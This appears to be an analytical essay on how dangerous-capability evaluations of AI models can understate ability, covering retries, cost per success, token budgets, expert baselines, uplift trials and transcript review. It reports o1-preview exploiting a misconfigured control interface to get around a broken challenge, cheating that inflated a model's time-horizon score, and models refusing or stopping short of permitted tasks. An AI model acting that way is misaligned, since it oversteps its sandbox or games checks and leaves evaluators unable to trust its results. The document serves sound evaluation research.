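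The corrected model card still argued that the model was probably unable to speed up AI research substantially, "given Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's poor median performance". This explicit argument for inability rests on the typical run, although the score of 0.73 reflects the best one. A research team that can run an agent 43 times and keep the best result has little reason to care about the median. In the later report, Google relied instead on an alert threshold, which it had set above human performance because RE-Bench tasks are short and need little background knowledge. That is a better argument because it doesn't depend on ignoring the model's best work, but the higher threshold gave little extra time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists a success rate of about 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on a pass-or-fail version of the tasks.

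Scoring a model by the best of many runs is fair only if someone can tell which run was best. The agent can see its score on all but one RE-Bench task, and for that task Google used the average across runs. The same rule makes sense for threat tasks. An attacker can try each exploit on a test machine and keep one that works, but a beginner with ten different laboratory protocols may not know which to follow. McFadyen and colleagues found that results on most benchmarks fell when they scored a model's first or last answer instead of its best. Results fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

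Feedback matters for a similar reason. When McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right. A hacker can get that kind of feedback from the target program, but no one can give it to a person planning an experiment that has never been done.

Evaluators who count several attempts also need to count the same number for every model. Google counts a hacking challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, but on one set of challenges it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts and other models 10 to 30. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 40% chance of solving a challenge in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead may come from the extra attempts.

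### What a rare success costs

An attacker who can retry cares more about the price of a success than about the success rate, so a rate of 1% or 2% is less reassuring than it looks. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring expected cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. On one cryptography challenge, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On a harder challenge, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average of $40.18 per run, or $965 per success.

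Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 2% of runs and each run costs $4. The expected cost per success is $200, and an attacker who spends about $600 on 149 runs has a 95% chance of at least one success. Many criminals could afford that. But an evaluator who makes only 20 runs has a 67% chance of seeing no successes, and might report that the model can't do the task.

The same arithmetic shows how much an evaluator has to spend before a failure means anything. By the rule of three, $n$ failures put the upper bound on the success rate at about $3/n$. If each run costs $c$, the expected cost per success is therefore at least

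$$\frac{c}{3/n} = \frac{nc}{3},$$

which is a third of what the evaluator has spent. After 20 failures at $4 each, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that a success costs more than about $27. Irregular contrasts a task that a model hasn't solved after $10,000 with one that evaluators gave up on after $2. By this calculation the bounds are about $3,300 and 67 cents. Both assume independent runs and no hurdle that blocks every attempt.

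Attackers may also pay less than the evaluator did. In Irregular's network challenge, successful runs cost only $7.15 on average because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while many failed runs continued to the 1,000-step limit. If every success came before a run had cost $15, an attacker who cut off all runs at that point would pay about $360 per success instead of $965. Prices also fall over time. Irregular notes that a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so a safety argument based on cost needs an expiry date.

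### When the attacker gets one chance

Cheap retries are no use to an attacker who must avoid being noticed. Irregular gives the example of a skilled group, often with ties to a state, that targets one live system. A failed attempt could alert the defenders or permanently close off that route, and exposure could have legal or political consequences. For such a group, the chance of success within a few attempts matters more than the cost, and a test with one attempt may be realistic.

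The risk of detection can be put into the calculation. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $d$ the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of eventual success is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

With $p$ at 2%, an attacker whom defenders never notice will eventually succeed. If each failure has a 1% chance of ending the campaign, the attacker succeeds 67% of the time. That falls to 9% if the chance is 20%, and to 2% if any failure ends the campaign. A 20% chance of detection per failure therefore removes most of the benefit of retrying.

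Scarce materials have the same effect. If someone has enough of a rare ingredient for only one experiment, a model that gets the instructions right on its tenth try is useful only if that person can tell which version is right before using the ingredient. This is more likely to apply to biological and chemical threats than to hacking, where copying a program costs nothing.

Still, a group that targets a live system can rehearse on its own copy of the software, so only the last stage is limited to one attempt. And a limit of one attempt per victim doesn't protect the public from an attacker who will accept any victim. With a 2% success rate and 1,000 similar targets, the attacker could expect to break into 20 of them. Irregular considers these wide-net attacks especially important because AI could let people carry them out who previously lacked the skill. For those threats, a one-attempt test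 adds a large extraneous difficulty.

### Do scores level off?

In AISI's hacking tests, success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that pace, the model would reach 50% at around 650 million tokens, and a run would cost about $130 if the cost grew in proportion from AISI's average of $10. A developer who called the model incapable after testing it with only 2 million tokens would be badly wrong, and might still be wrong after testing it with 50 million.

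The pace of improvement probably won't hold as budgets grow. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but the gains eventually shrank. The study measures progress in Elo points, a rating system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Making ten times as many independent attempts adds exactly 400 points, because the best result is ten times as likely to come from the larger batch. At smaller budgets, several systems gained more than 400 points from a tenfold longer run, since an agent can build on its earlier work. At the largest budgets, all of them gained less than 400 on average. Past some point, then, an attacker does better by starting again than by continuing the same run.

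Evaluators with a fixed budget have to trade off the length of each run against the number of attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. The ten short runs did better on average on all five benchmarks. They raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. The three newest models did worse with the short runs there, although the test had only 12 tasks. A rule-out test should therefore include some long runs as well as many short ones, and count a success in either.

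If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. An evaluator can then claim that the model rarely succeeds for less than a certain sum, which is enough if the relevant attackers have less to spend, but not that the model lacks the ability. How fast the score is rising also matters. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they compared on 71 hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, but they counted a gain of just 0.3 points between 25 million and 50 million tokens as improvement.

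A score that levels off well below the danger threshold is better evidence of inability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on The Last Ones before reaching the 100-million-token limit, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably done as much as it could. But they used only one fairly simple scaffold. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept repeating the same answer, and it might have got further with a scaffold that pushed it towards new ideas.

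A score that stays at zero as the token budget grows is harder to interpret. A model that needs 30 million tokens to finish The Last Ones would score zero on a pass-or-fail test at both 10 million and 20 million, and an evaluator might conclude that the extra tokens made no difference. AISI gives credit for each of the attack's 32 steps, so its evaluators could see such a model getting further with every increase in the budget, even before it finished.

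## What does it show when capable people fail the same test?

An evaluator who suspects that a proxy task contains a hurdle can give it to people who already do the real work, or something close to it. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own networks, can try a hacking challenge, and working virologists can sit a virology exam. If these experts often fail, the test demands something that the work doesn't, and a model's failure doesn't show that the model can't do the work. Goemans and colleagues accept this kind of baseline experiment as evidence that a proxy is adequate.

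The pass rate among capable people also helps evaluators decide how much weight to give a model's failure, if they assume that a capable model would pass as often as a capable person. If nine in ten capable people pass, as in the earlier example, a failure lowers the probability that the model is capable from, say, 50% to about 9%. If three in ten pass, the probability falls only to about 41%.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used a simple version of this check at METR. They wrote 71 very short software tasks and kept 66, dropping any that more than one human tester had failed. They also made sure that at least one person had completed each longer task. A single success rules out a flaw that makes the task impossible, such as a missing file, but a task that only one person in five can finish may still contain a serious difficulty unrelated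 to the ability being tested.

Watching people work can reveal difficulties that pass rates don't show. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An attacker has no answer to submit, so some of that time would be an extraneous difficulty under a tight time limit.

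### Virologists and the Virology Capabilities Test

Expert virologists get most of the questions wrong on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can troubleshoot difficult virology experiments. Experts wrote the questions. Each comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives the expert virologists' average score as 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resources except AI models and colleagues. The leading model of early 2025 beat 94% of them, even on questions from their own specialities.

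Much smaller models have since caught up with the experts. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows the company's 32-billion-parameter programming model scoring about the same as them on the VCT. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open models on a sister exam, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with scores ranging from 43.2% to 59.3%. Expert biologists score about 33% on that exam's questions from their own fields.

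When a model outscores the experts, a developer can't dismiss the score on the ground that even virologists fail, because any extraneous difficulty in the test made the high score harder to get. A high score still doesn't show that the model can guide someone through real laboratory work, but developers with scores like these can't use the exams to argue that their models lack the dangerous capability. Meta and Reflection AI argue instead that their models add little to the risk from open models that people can already download.

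The experts' results matter most for interpreting low scores. A model that gets 20% on the VCT has done about as well as a virologist, even though the score looks very poor. A score of 5% on 100 questions is fair evidence that the model does worse than experts on this exam, because a model as good as the experts would get about 22 right and almost never as few as five. The exam's format could still be the reason the model does worse.

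### Where the experts lose their marks

All-or-nothing scoring probably explains much of the experts' trouble. Someone who judges each statement correctly with probability $a$ will get a whole question with $m$ statements right with probability $a^m$, assuming the statements are independent and equally hard. The table shows the value of $a$ that each score would imply if every question had six statements.

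| Who answered | Questions fully correct | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 22.2% | 78% |
| Novices without AI | 5.1% | 61% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 81% |
| Someone guessing at random | 1.6% | 50% |

On this estimate, the experts were right about 78% of the statements. (The figure would be 69% if every question had four statements and 86% if every question had ten.) A scientist with a failed experiment may need to find only one real cause of the problem, so the demand for a perfect list of true statements is largely extraneous, though acting on a false statement could waste weeks. The 78% is also less impressive than it looks, because guessing would give 50%.

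The rarity of the knowledge seems to matter less. The molecular biology exam has the same format and scoring, but Reflection AI describes its subject as routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' comparison still scored only 32.5% on it, ten points more than on the VCT. The comparison is rough, because the two exams may differ in other ways. Pictures don't seem to be the main problem either, since experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part of the newer VCT version that Reflection AI used.

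It is harder to say how much the working conditions lowered the experts' scores. Virologists at work can ask a colleague, think about a problem overnight and run a small test to check an idea. The exam rules out all of this, and Zhang and colleagues have no scores for experts who worked without the restrictions. Extra time alone does little for people who lack the knowledge. The novices without AI had up to 90 minutes per question and scored only 5.1%.

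### Skilled people in unfamiliar code

Missing context can slow down even people with the right skills. Kwa and colleagues took five real requests for changes to METR's own software and compared the times of its maintainers, who knew the code well, with those of outside contractors. METR's contractors were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. The maintainers then graded the work from 0 to 1, where 0.75 or more meant that they could accept it without further changes. Four of the tasks allow a comparison:

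| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1.0 |
| Correct a statistical weighting | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Half of a two-part request (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1.0 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 |

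Suppose an evaluator had timed the maintainers and then set a seemingly generous limit of one hour. Every contractor would have run out of time, although three of the four eventually produced work that the maintainers would accept. The evaluator would have wrongly concluded that the contractors lacked the skill.

A test that gives a model unfamiliar material can cause the same mistake. Kwa and colleagues gave these tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and found that the contractors' times predicted the models' success much better than the maintainers' times did. Adding comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed in all 30 attempts. The request to correct the statistical weighting was one sentence long and makes little sense to anyone who doesn't know the code.

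This unfamiliarity is part of the real difficulty for a stranger who attacks a company's network, but it is extraneous for an insider or a group that has studied its target for months. If a model fails without their notes, that is weak evidence of what it could do for them.

However, the ratios can't be used to correct a model's score or time limit, because there are only four of them and the contractors and models struggled for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the tools the software used, whereas the models had trouble with the wider context of the code rather than with the tools.

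In a later test on real software projects, METR tried to avoid some of these problems by setting up a working environment for each task, so that the agent didn't have to install anything. In *Research Update* (2025), METR also considers whether the written requests relied on emails or chats that the agent couldn't see, and says it is confident that agents could solve the tasks anyway. Giving the same requests to a few outside programmers would test that judgement.

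### A laboratory trial that few people finished

Human uplift trials compare people who have AI help with people who don't. They resemble the threat more closely than an exam does, because they measure what a person can do with the model. They are still proxies, since participants do harmless tasks under rules no attacker would follow. Like any other test, a trial can also contain extraneous hurdles.

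*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

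The main measure was how many people completed a sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the rate by about three-quarters, multiplied it by more than two and a half, or had an effect anywhere in between.

A test that nearly everyone fails can show little difference between groups, a problem called a floor effect. If AI takes someone from a tenth of the way through a task to nine-tenths, the person still counts as a failure. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate survey of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds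 of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results suggest that the low completion rates hid some benefit. On one task that more than half of each group finished, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. A model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, and its 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no benefit.

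Hong and colleagues say that the low completion rates "limit informativeness" and that the trial was too small to detect significant effects. They conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed the work, but did provide a modest benefit. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

How reassuring the trial is depends on how large an effect would be dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, so a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, such as a fivefold increase. The confidence interval in the laboratory trial excludes an increase that large, so by this standard the result is useful evidence of safety. It is much weaker evidence for a developer worried about a twofold increase. The paper's measure of uplift,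 which divides people's performance with AI by their performance without it, is also unreliable when few people succeed. If nobody succeeds without AI and one lucky person succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. The paper treats an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability, but one success would be weak evidence for that.

The trial was harder than the threat task in some ways and easier in others. Participants couldn't ask anyone for advice or study the tasks outside the sessions, and they had to stop after eight weeks. But they had a fully equipped laboratory, unlimited attempts within the eight weeks, and models without the usual safety filters, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Because the trial was harder in some ways, its low completion rates can't show that novices with AI would fail outside it.

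The researchers compared the trial with what capable people could do and found that the pass mark for one task was too high for the small amount of material participants had received. Before learning who had used AI, the researchers cut the mark to a fifth of its original level, to match what their own staff could achieve.

Participants' limited skill with AI may also have reduced its benefit. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' VCT scores from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' average, but on many of the tests the models scored higher alone than novices did using them. An attacker could practise, so some of the difficulty participants had in using AI is extraneous. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check,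 so more use alone might not have helped.

A trial can also hide AI's benefit by giving both groups too much help. In one of Zhang and colleagues' longer tasks, every participant received the key scientific paper. People without AI scored 58.2% and people with it scored 53.4%, possibly because AI would have helped most with finding the right paper.

### When human results mislead

Some people fail because they stop trying. In Kwa and colleagues' study, skilled professionals succeeded in only 286 of about 460 attempts at the longer software tasks. They could earn money for up to eight hours on a task, yet their success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about an hour and a half. Some lacked the right expertise, and the payment scheme encouraged others to guess quickly or give up so that they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more, so the failures alone don't show that the tasks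 were full of hurdles.

Paid volunteers may give up on a proxy test that an attacker with a strong motive might work on for months. If they do, evaluators will overestimate the test's extraneous difficulty and give too little weight to a model's failure. This errs on the side of caution, but giving up is more dangerous in an uplift trial, because it pushes both groups' scores towards the minimum and can hide a benefit from AI.

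The tasks that are hard for people also differ from those that are hard for models. Cybench, a public collection of 40 hacking challenges, rates each challenge's difficulty by how quickly people solved it in competitions. Meta found that three of its four models solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. This is weak evidence by itself, because each of the three solved only one of the eight hard challenges, but it fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that models did worst on the visual questions that people found easiest. Human difficulty still predicts model performance well on average. Across METR's tasks, the time a person needed accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates. But human difficulty is a poor predictor for any single task, as the models' failure to add comments to ten files shows.

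A test that every expert passes can still contain extraneous difficulty for models. On the VCT and similar exams, Reflection AI found that some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the grading software treat the answers as missing. No human expert would have lost marks that way. Reflection AI removed the dollar signs before grading. Its models also had to answer without any tools, whereas the experts could search the internet, so the experts' scores can't show how much that restriction lowered the models' scores.

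Experts are also scarce, and a small group can't show that a test is fair. If all ten experts pass, the 95% lower bound on the pass rate is only 74%, so the test might still fail a quarter of capable people. Evaluators would need 59 experts, all of whom pass, to raise the bound to 95%. For the most serious threats, nobody can recruit people who have demonstrably carried out the dangerous task itself. A virologist's qualifications show an ability to do legitimate research, which only partly resembles what an attacker would have to do.

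## How can evaluators tell a hurdle from a missing skill?

When experts are too scarce to try out a test, evaluators can look for hurdles in the model's results. They can read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did. They can change the test and see whether the model starts to pass. They can also look for patterns across many tasks that a missing skill would be unlikely to produce.

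### Sorting failures by how easy they are to fix

METR's method for reviewing failures uses two sets of tasks. Evaluators improve the prompts, tools and training on a development set, then measure the model on a separate test set. On both, they read the failed runs and sort the causes into three groups:

- Spurious failures have little to do with the model's underlying ability and have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The scaffold might cut off part of the instructions, or the model might refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left.
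- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand a tricky technical concept or struggle to use information from earlier in a long task.
- Trade-offs have an easy fix for one task that could cause trouble on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere.

Bad habits, such as giving up early or waiting for a user's approval, are harder to classify. METR treats a habit as spurious if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, evaluators could train GPT-4 to recognise it reliably, and the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how many tokens a plan will use meets the last condition, but METR counts it as a real failure if the model guesses too high as often as too low.

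Evaluators then have to deal with every spurious failure on the test set. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. They should try to overcome real failures on the development set, but any that remain on the test set count as failures. They can either correct trade-off failures on the test set too, or make a reasonable effort to overcome them on the development set and count any that remain as failures.

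The choice of remedy for spurious failures can change the score a lot. Suppose a model passes 20 of 100 runs and reviewers judge 56 of the 80 failures spurious. Counting those 56 as successes gives a score of 76%. Rerunning them will probably give a lower score, because a model that gets past one obstacle may fail later for another reason. If the reruns pass at the same rate as the 44 runs without a spurious failure, 20 of which passed, the score will be about 45%. Counting all 56 as successes is the cautious option when arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and the argument is stronger if the model still falls short of the danger threshold.

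One kind of task bug in METR's list of spurious failures is close to extraneous difficulty. It covers difficulties that hinder the agent but were irrelevant to the people who tried the task. For example, a website may block visitors that behave like bots, an agent may miss a deadline because it is waiting for a busy server, or people may have relied on information without noticing that the agent didn't have it. The category excludes hurdles that also hindered people, such as a strange answer format that slowed everyone down, even if an attacker would never have to deal with them.

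METR based these categories on its experience with earlier models and described its advice as informed guesswork. Its *autonomy evals guide* warns that the method is labour-intensive and that misclassifying failures can make the estimate too high or too low.

### The review of OpenAI's o1

The first edition of OpenAI's *o1 system card* describes METR's 2024 tests of the o1 models. In a basic scaffold, o1-preview struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, and it did worse than existing public models. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, for instance by having the agent choose among several options at each step, and o1-preview did about as well as the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR thought only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limitations, and it concluded that it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

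OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports METR's estimate that around 70% of the full o1's failures were probably spurious, even after METR had tailored the scaffold. Some came from using tools incorrectly. The model already performed about as well as people with two hours per task, but METR did not consider this a good upper bound. The first changes to the scaffold had raised performance significantly, and METR did not know which tool formats o1 had used in training. The model had also solved a reasoning task that METR had never seen a public model solve.

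A little more work would not necessarily have removed all of the 70% of failures that METR called spurious. METR uses the term broadly, and a member of its staff estimated that, with earlier models, a small effort fixed about half of such issues. If the same was true of o1, a small effort could have fixed about 35% of its failures. For a model that passes 20 of every 100 runs, fixing 35% of the 80 failures, or 28 runs, could raise the score to as much as 48%. A developer whose danger threshold was 30% could then no longer argue that the model was safely below it.

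A later review had a smaller effect. In November 2025, METR read many failed runs by an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent lacked. Excluding them raised the model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) from 162 to 208 minutes, which was well within the original confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes and did not change METR's conclusion. GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28%, so the faulty tasks had barely affected the comparison between the two models.

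### Finding faults in thousands of transcripts

A large evaluation produces too many transcripts for people to read them all, so the UK AI Security Institute combined reading with automated searches in a study of 6,390 transcripts. These came from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking challenges. The institute identified the models only by labels such as A1 and B4.

Reviewers began with a sample of failed runs on ten challenges. In some runs, the model refused the task outright. In others, it attempted the task but stopped before finishing, which the institute calls a soft refusal. For example, it might declare the task impossible or give the user instructions for completing it.

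Refusals badly distorted B4's results. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in those transcripts 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered these refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute concluded that it could not comment on B4's ability to solve challenges that the model had not attempted. An argument that a model lacks a capability has to hold even with every safeguard removed, so a refusal is not evidence for it.

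Soft refusals are harder to interpret, because a model may stop because it has run out of ideas or out of a habit that a better prompt would break. A1 ended one attempt with a message about lacking access to the program it was meant to analyse. The message doesn't show whether the program was missing or A1 had failed to find it, but an evaluator can check the test environment.

Different searches of the same transcripts can give different impressions. A keyword search found warnings about the developer's usage policy in 31% of B5's transcripts and a stock refusal in 10%. But when the institute had another language model scan individual messages from 20 challenges, ten solved and ten unsolved, it found almost no signs of refusal by B5. The scan covered only part of the data and could not read tool calls or hidden reasoning. An evaluator who relied on it alone would have thought B5 had engaged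 with nearly everything.

The institute also found that one developer's reasoning models had barely used their reasoning mode, although the evaluators had set it to "high". The models' scores may therefore understate their abilities, and evaluators could not have found this problem from pass/fail results alone.

Researchers on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project that runs agents on many benchmarks, found in other logs that instructions about when to abstain from answering conflicted with the scaffold's prompts and lowered accuracy. Kirgis and colleagues collect this and similar cases. They report that adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%, and that a scoring bug in one of METR's task suites led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators can also clearly see in logs when a web page blocked an agent, for example with a CAPTCHA, whereas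 the score records only a failure.

Transcripts can show that a task was impossible to solve as intended. In one hacking challenge that OpenAI gave o1-preview, the target machine failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface and used it to start an altered copy of the challenge that printed the flag. A less resourceful model would have failed every time, and its score would have looked like a lack of hacking skill.

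### Bias and disagreement among reviewers

A review that covers only failures can raise a score but never lower it, because reviewers will find correct answers that the grader rejected but not passes that the model got by luck or cheating. METR called its own review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "highly biased" for this reason. When the score is used to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, this bias errs on the side of caution. The greater danger is that a developer who wants a low score will accept spurious failures as real or throw out inconvenient passes. METR says reviewers must not use their discretion to lower the total score, and it treats a significant drop after exclusions and reruns as evidence of gaming.

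Kirgis and colleagues tried to limit bias when they examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones, and used these to write instructions for AI judges. The judges read each log without seeing the grade and decided whether the agent deserved to pass. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

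The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The 13 agents had an average chance of 20.8% of completing a task five times out of five. This rose to 40.0% when the researchers excluded the faulty tasks, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty ones. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers looked for faults, since low scores were one of the signs they used. The measure is also very strict. A fault that makes an agent fail one time in five greatly lowers its chance of five straight successes, but hardly matters to an attacker who needs only one.

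After finishing their analysis, Kirgis and colleagues discovered that another team had already found many of the same faults. The overlap is reassuring, although the two analyses did not fully agree.

Even a fairly accurate AI judge can give a misleading count of spurious failures. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 failures are spurious and a judge classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It will flag as spurious 90 of the 100 spurious failures and 90 of the 900 real ones. Half of its flags will be wrong, and evaluators will report that 18% of the failures were spurious instead of 10%. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a judge's labels with human ones on transcripts that weren't used to write its instructions.

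Reviewers can also agree on what happened but disagree on how to score it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure. For a dangerous capability, the right choice depends on whether the shortcut would work outside the test. An unexpected way into a network is as useful to an attacker as the intended one, but an answer file left in the test environment would not help them.

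Finding a fault in a failed run doesn't prove that the fault caused the failure. If a tool error appears in 60% of failed runs and 55% of successful ones, it probably explains few of the failures. Even a large difference can mislead, because harder tasks usually lead to longer runs, which contain more errors of every kind. To find out whether an error causes failures, evaluators have to remove it and run the test again.

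### Removing the hurdle and supplying the answer

An ablation removes one suspected hurdle and leaves everything else unchanged. Google's Naptime experiment was similar but removed several hurdles at once. It also helps to give the model the key insight the task depends on, such as which function in a program contains the flaw. If the model still fails, the missing insight can't be the whole explanation.

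Here is an invented example. A model has to find a flaw in a program, exploit it and report the result in an awkward format. Evaluators suspect that the format is a hurdle, so they make four versions of the task and run each one 20 times:

| | No hint | Hint that reveals the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| With the hurdle | 0 passes | 2 passes |
| Without the hurdle | 9 passes | 18 passes |

The original test, at the top left, suggests that the model can't do the task. But with the hint, the model passes 18 times without the hurdle and only twice with it, so the hurdle stops about nine in ten of the runs that would otherwise succeed. With the hurdle removed (bottom row), the model passes nine times without the hint and 18 times with it, so it finds the flaw by itself about half the time.

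In the formula $p = s \times h$, $s$ is 45% and $h$ is about 11%, so the model should pass the original test about 5% of the time. At that rate, it has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so the 20 failures are unsurprising. Those failures alone would have put the upper bound on the pass rate at 14%, about a third of the model's real success rate.

If the model had passed 18 times with the hint but never without it, even after evaluators removed the hurdle, it would probably have lacked the insight, and the original failures would have been good evidence of that. If it had failed nearly every time even with the hint and without the hurdle, either the test would have contained another hurdle or the model would have lacked some other skill, such as writing the exploit.

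With only 20 runs per version, the estimates are rough. Two passes are compatible with true pass rates from about 1% to 32%, and nine passes with rates from 23% to 68%. The differences in the table are too large to be due to chance, but a milder hurdle that cut the passes from nine to five could easily be missed.

A hint can also hide a hurdle. If evaluators tell the model where the flaw is, it doesn't have to spend tokens searching, so a tight token limit that would stop most runs without the hint might seem harmless. Evaluators should therefore also vary the limit without giving the hint.

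Removing hurdles one at a time can fail to reveal them when a test has several. If a crucial tool is broken and the grader also rejects correct answers, fixing either fault alone leaves the score unchanged. A better method is to remove every suspected hurdle and then restore each one by itself. With five suspected hurdles, this takes seven versions of the test, including the original, or 140 runs at 20 per version. Testing every combination would take 32 versions and 640 runs. The smaller design can still miss hurdles that lower scores only in combination, such as a missing tool and a tight token limit.

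### Published tests with partial help

Developers have published tests that give a model help, but they usually don't vary the hurdles as well. To test whether GPT-4o could act autonomously, OpenAI gave it tasks such as setting up an open language model on a cloud account. OpenAI also used simplified versions that offered hints or covered only one part of a task. GPT-4o scored 0% on the full tasks. For o1, OpenAI chose tasks that represented necessary steps towards autonomous action. The model did well on the smaller tasks, but after inspecting its work by hand, OpenAI did not count it as passing the main ones.

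If a model passes each part of a task but fails the whole, it may be unable to combine the parts, or the whole may contain a hurdle that the parts lack. Suppose a task has six parts and the model passes each one 80% of the time. If the parts are independent, it should complete the whole task about 26% of the time and fail 20 full attempts in a row only about 0.2% of the time. If it does fail all 20, evaluators should look at what the full task adds, such as a token limit that covers all the parts together or a file that one part has to pass on to the next. The full task also requires planning a long piece of work, which is a real skill that the model may lack.

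METR varied two likely hurdles, the token limit and the scaffold, in its tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, but the model seemed to do much worse with it than with METR's, reaching an estimated time horizon of less than an hour. The scaffolds ran on different sets of tasks, so the comparison was imperfect, but both checks make it less likely that the token limit or an unsuitable scaffold explains the model's failures.

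### Rating what each question demands

Ablations take many runs for each task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates the questions, using 18 rubrics that each score one kind of demand from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover demands that the researchers call extraneous. A separate scale measures a third extraneous demand, how hard it is to guess the answer.

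A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks, producing a collection called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). For example, the well-known puzzle that asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moves it without Sally knowing might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

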